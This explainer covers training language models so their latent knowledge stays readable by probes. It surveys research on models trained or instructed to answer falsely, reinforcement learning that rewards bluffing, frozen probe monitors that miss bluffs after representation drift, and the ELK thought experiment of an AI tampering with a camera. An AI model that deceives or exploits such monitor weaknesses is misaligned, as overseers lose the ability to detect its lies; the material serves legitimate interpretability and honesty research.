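# Latent knowledge regularisers: training language models so that what they know can be read from their activations

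## Latent knowledge, probes and regularisers

A latent knowledge regulariser is an addition to a language model's training that keeps the model's latent knowledge readable to people who inspect its internal states. Latent knowledge is the information those states carry, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. The regulariser is usually an extra term in the training loss, the number that training reduces, but it is sometimes a constraint on the internal states themselves. The name covers a family of methods rather than one established technique, and most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

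Researchers are interested in such methods because a model's answers are sometimes a poor guide to its internal states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether candidate conclusions followed from lists of premises. Half of the 1,200 candidates did follow. The other half differed from a true conclusion by one edit, most often a reversed negation. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50 per cent. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's intermediate activations and tested it on arguments with logical structures that were not in the classifier's training data, where it judged 89.8 per cent of the candidates correctly.

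*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, gives a more general reason to expect such gaps. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and one trained to write what people rate highly may output errors that the raters cannot detect. Researchers have also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning "quirky" models to answer wrongly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts that simple classifiers could still recover right answers from these models' internal states. The problem of getting a model to report its internal knowledge is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

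### Activations and linear probes

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as reading the current vector, computing something from it and adding the result back in. The vector at a given layer and token is called the activation, or hidden state, and is written h below. At the top of the stack, the model converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then turns the logits into probabilities.

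The basic training signal is the language-modelling loss, the average over a text of −log P(next token | tokens so far). A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. The formula does not include the activation h, so training shapes activations only to the extent that they help predict text. A layer can therefore store a fact in any form that later layers can use, and can drop it once no later layer uses it.

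A linear probe is the simplest instrument for finding out what h contains:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight from the list w, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and maps the total to a value p between 0 and 1 with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). To fit it, a researcher collects activations with known labels, such as those from true and false statements, and chooses w and b so that p is near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones. The model's own weights don't change. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along that direction.

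Researchers keep probes this simple because a large enough classifier could learn the task itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. The same doubt can arise with small probes, such as those in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), which predict the first digit of a correct sum when the model gets the sum wrong. These probes predicted the sum with high accuracy only in deeper layers. If they had read the two numbers from the activations and learned to add them, they should have predicted the sum about as well as they predicted the numbers. This suggests that the model had computed something like the answer, although the paper does not claim that the model represents the answer cleanly.

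### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe for truth scores four statements as follows.

| Statement | True or false | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity | True | 0.9 |
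| Spiders have six legs | False | 0.6 |
| Whales are mammals | True | 0.4 |
| The Moon is larger than the Earth | False | 0.2 |

Two true statements and two false ones make four true-false pairs. The copper statement scores higher than both false ones. The whale statement scores higher than the one about the Moon but lower than the one about spiders. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

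The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If something pushed all four scores above 0.5 without changing their order, a rule that accepts everything over 0.5 would accept all four statements and be right half the time, while the AUC stayed at 0.75. Something very close to this happened in Qwen3-0.6B. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's logit for NO from its logit for YES and found that this margin, without a probe, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The probe reached 0.964. But all 1,200 margins fell on the YES side, on average 4.6 standard deviations from the cut-off. Changing only the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, so most of the information about validity that was missing from the model's answers was already present in its output logits. The probe's AUC was higher than the margin's by 0.076 in this model and by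 0.008 in a model from the same family with 8 billion parameters.

Part of the probe's score also came from cues other than logic. When the researchers deleted the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, against 0.962 when the premises were included; many of the altered conclusions looked implausible on their own. False conclusions that swap the roles of two things but otherwise use the same words are more informative. On these, the score fell to 0.592 without the premises but was still 0.915 with them.

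A misplaced cut-off cannot explain every gap. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported a 40 per cent difference between the accuracy of probes on LLaMA-7B and the accuracy of the model's generated answers, on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That comparison is loose, because the probe judged proposed answers while the model had to produce its own, and it is possible to recognise a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes a tighter comparison by pairing right and wrong answers to the same question. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of these pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score may come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations.

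One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Two of the six candidate answers were right, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability that the model Gemma 2 9B would generate each answer ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. Its probability of calling the answer true when asked did so in five, and a linear probe did so in all eight. Over three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's score exceeded the best output-based score by 40 per cent on average, with 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 7.2 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Because the measure depends only on order, a constant bias toward YES could not have produced these differences. The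 comparison does favour the probe in one respect, because it learned from labelled examples and the output scores did not.

### The general loss

Everything so far measures a model after training. A regulariser intervenes during training, and in its most common form the objective is

total loss = task loss + λ × readability loss

The task loss is the loss that training would minimise without the regulariser. The readability loss is low when a probe or some other reader can extract the desired information from h, and the weight λ sets how much main-task performance the developer will give up for readability. For a linear probe and a label y that is 1 or 0, the usual readability loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when p is close to y.

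Training lowers a loss by computing its gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each adjustable number, and taking a small step against it. The effect of the readability term therefore depends on which numbers the developer leaves adjustable. If only w and b can move, this is ordinary probing and regularises nothing. If the probe is fixed and only the model's weights can move, the activations shift until the probe's outputs match the labels. The gradient with respect to the activation is then (p − y)w. For a true statement that the probe scores at 0.3, this equals −0.7w, so a step against it would push h along w. If both the probe and the model can move, the probe becomes an auxiliary head, a small predictor trained together with the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) introduced RECAP, a method of this sort.

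In all these versions, the gradient of the readability term reaches only the layers that help compute h. The layers above, which turn h into an answer, may learn to use the information if that lowers the task loss, but the readability term does not train them to do so.

The task loss can be something other than plain language modelling. Supervised fine-tuning applies the language-modelling loss to example answers that the developer wants the model to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or another model rewards them, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant that samples several answers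 to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

The experiments also repeatedly use KL penalties and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty increases the training loss when the model's output probabilities P move away from those of a reference model Q. The penalty is the sum of P log(P/Q) over the possible tokens. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For example, instead of learning a whole new 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it learns two thin matrices whose product has that shape. At rank 8, these contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. An adapter can be switched on and off. *Split Personality Training* stores an "honest persona" in an adapter that stays inactive until the main model has responded.

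### Keeping, reading and saying

A regulariser may be meant to keep information in the activations, to make it easier to read there, or to make the model output it. Papers often shift between these aims, but achieving one does not imply achieving the others.

An activation can contain information that a linear probe cannot read. If an activation has two entries, each either 1 or −1, and a statement is true exactly when they have the same sign, then the activation fully determines whether the statement is true. Yet every linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the four possible cases. Training could add a third entry that records whether the statement is true, which would raise the best linear probe's AUC to 1 without adding any information. If the model has instead discarded a fact by the layer in question, no probe, linear or otherwise, can recover it from that activation. A linear probe's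 low score is therefore not enough to tell whether the information is missing or is present in a form the probe cannot read.

Information that can be read from a model's activations may also have no effect on its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a minimal example. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the final activation equals Z, and the model's logits for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always below zero, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the activation is always right, and Z can also be read from the second logit. Real models show the same pattern less cleanly. In one condition in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739 on trials that the model had got wrong,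 37 times chance.

Later layers may not even use the information that a probe reads. One test is to replace an activation with one from a different input and see whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations of the object tokens, but replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens' activations flipped predictions, although probes could read little of the count from them. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence about what causes a model's behaviour, and a regulariser that raises the score may not change the behaviour.

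Moving the cut-off in Qwen3-0.6B improved its answers without changing its activations, so a gain in accuracy after regularised training does not show that the model's internal states have become more readable.

Researchers at Anthropic define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and a dishonest response as one that contains a lie. Honesty in this sense means that the model's assertions match what it internally represents as true, whether or not they are accurate. A model that repeats a wrong date it learned in training is honest but inaccurate. A probe alone does not establish whether a response is honest, because a probe trained on labels of true and false finds whatever in the activations correlates with those labels. That may be the model's own judgement or, as with the logic puzzles, partly the plausibility of the sentence.

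### Training heads, frozen probes and fresh probes

The head trained with the model is a poor test of readability, because its loss can fall when readability has not improved. If a word occurs in one passage in a hundred, a head that always predicts "absent" is right 99 per cent of the time but has an AUC of 0.5. Dingeto encountered this failure with 512 target words. The head's loss fell, but an independent probe could read none of the words from the activations. A head can also memorise its training examples. And since the head and the model changed together, a low loss shows that they fit each other, but a different probe may not be able to read the same information.

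A frozen probe, which a researcher fits once and then applies unchanged while the model goes on training, has a different weakness, which is that the model can come to represent the same information in different coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under standard technical assumptions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations related by h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix. A probe with weights w has an exact counterpart on the new activations, with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and an adjusted constant, but applying the old weights to h′ can produce nonsense. Such changes during training are called representation drift. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee against drift, because it constrains only the outputs.

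Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on code. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, about twice the drop for a probe refitted at each checkpoint, which fell to 0.792. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) likewise found that, after other kinds of fine-tuning, retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), frozen probes still ranked examples about as well as refitted ones, with AUC typically differing by no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate.

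Using a frozen probe to supply the training signal raises a concern besides drift. Training changes the model's weights specifically to alter the probe's output, and that output can change while the information stays where it was, in directions the probe ignores.

The appropriate check in all these cases is a fresh probe, which a researcher fits from scratch on the finished model's activations and scores on held-out data. If versions of one question appear in both the probe's training data and the held-out data, the probe can succeed by recognising the question. Villuri and colleagues therefore withheld whole logical structures, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) scored each answer with a probe that had not trained on its question. An unregularised model needs its own fresh probe and the same data split, since only the difference between the two scores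 can count as an effect of the regulariser. In what follows, "decodable" means readable by a fresh probe on held-out data.

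## How much stays readable after ordinary training

A regulariser has to make knowledge more readable than ordinary training does. If a newly trained probe can already recover nearly everything from an ordinary model, an extra loss term can add little and may still reduce main-task performance. Most experiments that measure this baseline make a model give wrong answers on purpose, then probe its activations for the right ones.

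### Right answers for Alice, wrong answers for Bob

The quirky models mentioned earlier come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers assembled 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and labelled every question twice, once correctly and once according to a specific mistake. In the addition set, the mistaken labels count a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, so "12 + 34 = 56" is true and "12 + 34 = 46" is false. The researchers then fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which produced 96 models. Prompts containing the name Alice were paired with correct answers and prompts containing Bob with mistaken ones, so each model answers the same question differently depending on the name.

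The main test was to fit linear probes on Alice's prompts and apply them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe can do well by learning to predict either. On Bob's prompts, the two differ where Bob is mistaken, and a probe will repeat his mistakes only if it learned to predict the model's answer rather than the truth.

To score the probes, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each one closed:

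share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's mistaken labels. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best of seven linear methods, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering 75 per cent of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89 per cent. This method reads two activations, one from the question with "true" appended and one with "false" appended. Contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels, recovered 54 per cent in the hardest test.

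Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some in later layers tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as the best layer's probe.

These scores measure how well a probe transfers from one context to another, and they understate how much information the activations contain. A probe fitted on Bob's own prompts with correct labels recovered 98.4 per cent of the gap. In the final layer, the truth was almost as decodable on Bob's prompts, where the model answered wrongly (AUC 0.862), as on Alice's, where it answered correctly (0.867).

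However, the fine-tuning was gentle and continued to reward correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so the model still had to work them out. Most of the models also used rank-8 LoRA adapters. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's share in the hardest test fell from 76 to 69 per cent (these averages leave out the largest model). Varied wording had a smaller effect on this method. In Mistral 7B, mixing question templates lowered its share from 87 to 83 per cent, but lowered that of contrast-consistent search from 67 per cent to about zero.

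### A reward that teaches bluffing

Quirky models give wrong answers because they were trained on wrong answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, instead induced wrong answers through reinforcement learning that rewarded unsupported claims.

Their main task is a logic puzzle. Each question lists some facts, some rules and a goal, and asks whether the goal follows. Suppose the facts are p1 and p2. One rule says that p1 and p2 together give p3, and another says that p3 gives p4. The goal p4 is then derivable. If the second rule requires p6 instead of p3, and nothing supplies p6, then p4 is underivable. The real questions use 20 symbols. The researchers made each underivable question by changing one symbol in a rule of a derivable question, so the two can't be told apart by their length or number of rules. The model must support DERIVABLE with a proof and UNDERIVABLE with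 a complete list of what does follow, and a program checks both.

The reward is 1 for DERIVABLE with a valid proof, b for DERIVABLE without one, r for UNDERIVABLE with a correct list, and 0 for UNDERIVABLE with an incorrect list. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproved claims to represent claims such as "this program is correct", which tests can refute but cannot confirm.

On an underivable question, the answer DERIVABLE is a bluff, and it always receives reward b. An honest attempt receives r only if the list is correct, so if that happens with probability p, its average reward is pr. Suppose b and r are both 0.6 and p is 0.77. In a GRPO group with four bluffs and four honest attempts, the bluffs receive 0.6 each and the attempts average 0.46, so the group averages 0.53. The bluffs are above the group average, so training makes them more likely. This suggests that honest attempts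 persist if pr/b is greater than 1 and die out if it is less than 1.

The full condition has another term. Derivable questions also reward the answer DERIVABLE, and an update on one question shifts the model's answers to others. For a single training step to make the model more honest, to a first approximation,

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where κ measures the pull from the derivable questions, and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards questions on which the model still gives both answers. Both terms move during training. The pull fades as the model settles on the right answer to the derivable questions. The success rate rises, because only correct lists earn r. A run that starts slightly below the threshold can therefore recover if the honest attempts improve before they die out. This is the race in the title.

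The experiments largely confirmed this. Honesty here is the share of held-out underivable questions that the model answered with UNDERIVABLE. With a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion parameters, on questions that need two levels of proof, every run with pr/b at 0.80 or below collapsed. At 0.95, honesty in all four runs fell to between 6 and 48 per cent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. Four control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no reward for improvement, and all four collapsed. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, on this task or on the others, which were judging Python programs and answering school mathematics problems. But when the reward for honesty was too high, at a ratio of 3, two code models judged about half of the correct programs to be buggy.

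### Refit and frozen probes after the collapse

Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to separate derivable from underivable questions. It used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For the two-level questions they chose layer 27, where the probe was 99 per cent accurate, and for questions with three-level proofs they chose layer 29, where it was 90 per cent accurate. They applied this probe, unchanged, to every trained model and also fitted a fresh probe on each. The table gives some of their results.

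| Run | Honesty | Fresh probe's accuracy | Frozen probe's accuracy | Frozen probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, pr/b = 0.60 | 0% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0.935 |
| Two levels, pr/b = 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| Two levels, pr/b = 0.95, random payment | 0% | 98.8% | 59.6% | 0.981 |
| Two levels, pr/b = 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |
| Three levels, pr/b = 0.80 | 0% | 89.6% | 54.6% | 0.924 |
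| Three levels, pr/b = 2.00 | 93% | 89.2% | 92.1% | 0.972 |

In the ten runs on two-level questions that collapsed, the fresh probe's accuracy was 97.5 to 98.8 per cent, so the difference between derivable and underivable questions was about as decodable as before. The frozen probe's accuracy fell to between 51 and 73 per cent, but its AUC was 0.92 to 0.99. In the six collapsed runs on three-level questions, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.95.

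The frozen probe still ranked the questions well, but its scores had shifted. A score above 0 meant "derivable". Underivable questions averaged between −18 and −9 in the runs that stayed honest, but between +2 and +13 in the ten collapsed runs, which put their averages above the threshold. Derivable questions in the collapsed runs averaged between +22 and +27.

| Question | Frozen probe's score before training | Score after the collapse |
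|---|---|---|
| Derivable A | 24 | 25 |
| Derivable B | 20 | 22 |
| Underivable C | −10 | 9 |
| Underivable D | −14 | 4 |

Before training, a cutoff of 0 sorts all four questions correctly. After training, the same cutoff classifies all four as derivable, and a monitor still using it would have missed most of the bluffs. A and B still score higher than C and D, so a cutoff of 15 would sort the questions correctly again, but finding it requires labelled questions and the trained model's activations.

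Representation drift can damage a frozen probe in different ways, which the measurements in the table help to tell apart. If the frozen probe loses accuracy but keeps its AUC, its scores have shifted, and a new cutoff repairs it. If its AUC falls while a fresh probe still does well, the information now lies along another direction, and the probe needs refitting. If the fresh probe gets worse too, the information has become harder to read linearly or has disappeared. The collapsed runs mostly show a shift in scores. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi in which GRPO rotated the probe's direction but left a refitted probe as accurate as before.

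One explanation for the shift is that the frozen probe was partly detecting the answer the model was about to give. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered nearly all the two-level questions correctly, so a probe fitted to derivability could also have learned to predict the word DERIVABLE. A probe on Alice's prompts can likewise learn either the truth or the output. Training that made the model answer DERIVABLE everywhere would then raise the probe's scores for underivable questions without erasing the difference between the classes. Consistent with this, the frozen probe's AUC in the collapsed runs was at least 0.99 at layer 25, which is slightly further from the output. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the explanation directly.

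### Fine-tuning only on wrong answers

In both experiments, training still gave the model some incentive to use the truth. Quirky models had to answer Alice correctly, and a valid proof in the logic task earned more than an unproved claim. Zolfaghari (2026) removed this incentive in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. For each of five models, Zolfaghari trained one LoRA adapter only on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and another only on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" variants.

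| Model | Best layer | AUC | AUC without fine-tuning | AUC on MMLU subjects | AUC on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 1.000 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.000 | 0.84 | 1.000 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 1.000 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 1.000 | 0.82 | 0.993 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 23 | 0.9997 | 0.73 | 0.913 | 0.54–0.56 |

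The probe only had to identify which variant an activation came from, which it could do without any information about the truth, so its near-perfect scores do not show that the dishonest models still represented the right answers. Zolfaghari ran a control with two adapters trained on random data unrelated to honesty. These were also almost perfectly distinguishable, with an AUC of about 0.99 or higher from layer 1 onwards. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a recognisable trace whatever the data contain. This trace's direction overlapped little with the honest-dishonest direction (the average cosine similarity was below 0.05), so the two signals are not identical. But in four of the five models the AUC was already at its maximum, which makes it hard to tell how much the trace contributed.

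How early Zolfaghari's probes succeed is another reason for caution. They separated the variants perfectly within the first three layers of four models, whereas Mallen and colleagues found little signal of any kind in early layers. A general trace of the adapter could appear that early, but the model is less likely to have worked out the answer to the question by then.

The direction also failed on reworded questions, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 paraphrases, which is close to guessing. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the surface wording, but this is hard to reconcile with the results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that presumably share even less wording with the training set. Adding the direction to the honest model's activations did not clearly show whether it has a causal role, because the rate of wrong answers changed irregularly and the text often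 broke down into repeated words.

The AUC of 0.72 to 0.84 for the models without fine-tuning is the figure closest to a measure of knowledge. That comparison involves only one model, so the AUC must come from differences between the correct and incorrect examples. To find out whether the knowledge survived in the dishonest variant, a researcher would have to fit a new probe on that variant alone and measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Zolfaghari did not do this and does not claim that the dishonest models know the truth.

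### Instructions to lie

A prompt can make a model answer wrongly without changing its weights, so the model loses nothing it learned in training. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements, with instructions to be truthful, to be deceptive, or simply to assess the statement. On affirmative statements, the deceptive instruction reduced Llama's accuracy from 97 to 10 per cent and Gemma's from 98 to 16 per cent. Accuracy on negated statements fell less, from 93 to 32 per cent for Llama and from 95 to 44 per cent for Gemma.

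Long and colleagues fitted probes at each layer, at the last token before the answer, and tested them on topics absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma under all three instructions. However, the probes were trained to predict the answer that the instruction called for. Under the deceptive instruction this is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the probe's sign gives an equally accurate probe for truth. The result shows that true and false statements remain distinguishable, but not whether the activations represent the truth, the planned lie or both.

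The researchers also compared the activations using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In Llama, the average features under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The average features under truthful and neutral instructions remained almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Long and colleagues suggest that the model preserves the facts and that later layers select the opposite word. They did not test this with an intervention, and the large shift in the middle of the network suggests that deceptive instructions change more than the final choice of word.

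### Why a readable direction need not drive the answer

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports such interventions on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in the same setting. The probe used a truth direction at layer 20, and its labels recorded whether each statement was actually true. Under the deceptive instruction, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, while only 40 per cent of the model's answers were correct.

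They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break this direction into parts. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and, for a given input, a strength fᵢ. The activation h is approximately the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ, so the probe's score can be split up in the same way:

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features first by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature is aligned with the probe. They then ranked them by the gradient of the model's output, which measures how much the difference between its True and False logits changes when fᵢ changes slightly. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features most closely aligned with the probe were not those to which the answer was most sensitive.

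They then removed sets of 16 features from the activation and let the model finish its computation. The table gives the share of answers that flipped between True and False and the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
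| Largest contribution to the probe's score (learned selection) | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. This can happen because any feature that tends to occur with true statements can receive weight in the probe, whether or not later layers use it. Alignment also doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 2 adds 0.6. The learned selection, which accounted for strength, flipped the most answers.

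The title overstates the result if it is taken to describe the whole probe. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the entire truth direction, 18.1 per cent of answers flipped, so the model made some use of it. They found that one cannot tell from the probe's weights alone which parts matter. The finding comes from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

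The interventions also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that were high in both rankings flipped 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features had pushed the model towards answering True whether or not the statement was true. A regulariser that strengthens a readable direction could likewise change a model's answers without making them more truthful.

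### Whether readability needs protecting

The evidence against needing a regulariser comes from fresh probes. Mallen and colleagues recovered nearly all of the truth gap from models trained to make errors, and Bottman and Oblomkov's fresh probes lost at most about two percentage points in the collapsed runs on two-level questions. On tasks like these, a regulariser could hardly improve decodability. Ravulapalli and Chadha's results suggest one may be needed, since even their fresh probes lost accuracy during ordinary GRPO training.

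The studies that found small losses in readability used small or medium-sized models and trained them fairly lightly, for 100 to 160 steps in the logic experiments. Their training also kept rewarding the model for using the information that the probes later recovered. Readability might fall further if the model never needed to use the truth during training. Zolfaghari's design comes closest to testing this, but its probes do not measure whether the right answer remains.

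The results are less consistent on whether an old probe can be trusted. Mallen and colleagues' probes transferred well from Alice to Bob within the same model. Bottman and Oblomkov's frozen probe still ranked examples well, but its cutoff no longer worked, and Zolfaghari's direction failed even on paraphrases. People who want to keep using a probe after further training have a stronger reason to regularise than people who can fit a new one.

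Refitting the probe is also the easier remedy. In the logic experiments, it took 560 labelled questions for each trained model and required no change to the training. It does not work for questions whose answers nobody can check, which are the main concern of research on eliciting latent knowledge. For these, a probe has to learn from easier questions and transfer to harder ones. In the quirky models, even the best probe recovered a smaller share of the truth gap after this transfer, although the activations contained nearly all of the information.

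## Regularising the reader instead of the model

The study of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) began with questions whose answers nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety. They wanted to train a reader that reports what a model knows even when its trainers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. They take the model as given and regularise the reader.

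### The diamond and the camera

An automated vault protects a diamond. People can see the room through a camera, but the vault has too many moving parts for them to operate, so an AI system chooses the actions. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor, people rate the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video they rate highest.

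Some sequences look good because they interfere with the camera. Suppose one lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. People who watch the predicted video see a diamond and approve. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must compute, somewhere in its activations, that something would cover the lens.

To extract that information, the trainers add a second output network called the reporter. It takes the predictor's internal state and a question, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and outputs an answer. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly about harder ones.

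Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's state and outputs what a person who saw them would believe.

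| Scene | In the training data | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | No | No | Yes |

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a lower loss than a reader that reports the truth. The probes fitted on Alice's prompts had a similar ambiguity, but there the alternative to the truth was the model's output, and here it is what people believe.

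Better training data helps only up to a point. Someone who operates the vault knows what they did to the camera, so they can correctly label tricks that would fool an observer. AI assistants might extend human understanding further. However, a reporter that simulates the best-informed person available would fit all of these labels too, and would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues therefore turned to penalties on how the reporter works:

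reporter's loss = error on the answers + λ × penalty

This loss resembles the general one given earlier, but training changes only the reporter's parameters, so the predictor's activations stay the same. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same error, and the penalty determines which has the lower loss.

The researchers tested each penalty on paper by looking for a possible predictor that would give the human simulator the lower penalty. To keep the cases concrete, they assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities.

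### Complexity and computation time

A complexity penalty adds a term to the reporter's training loss that depends on its parameters, for example the sum of their squares. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people interpret the whole scene. The direct translator should be smaller because the predictor has already computed where everything is, so the translator needs only definitions.

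That is true only while the definitions are short. The size of the human simulator depends on the human, but the translator can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. Suppose people in this world recognise large objects by their size and movement, while the predictor tracks single cells. The human simulator can describe an object in a line, such as "13 cells, moves in a straight line at speed 2". The translator needs the exact pattern of cells, which takes far more space than the description when the object has thousands of cells, so the penalty selects the human simulator.

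Penalising computation time instead of size has a better chance of working. The human simulator must interpret the video from scratch, whereas the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the answer to a simple question may be spread over many of them, and collecting it takes time. Simulating a person is then faster, provided the training scenes are easy for people to interpret. Harder scenes do not necessarily help, because if interpreting a scene meant breaking a code, the predictor would fail along with the human simulator, and the translator would gain no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen training set would favour the translator, and they left the question for further research.

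### Charging for late variables

The predictor computes the predicted video last. The human simulator needs that video, while the direct translator can use variables computed earlier. This suggests penalising the reporter for all the computation that produces the variables it reads, as well as for its own.

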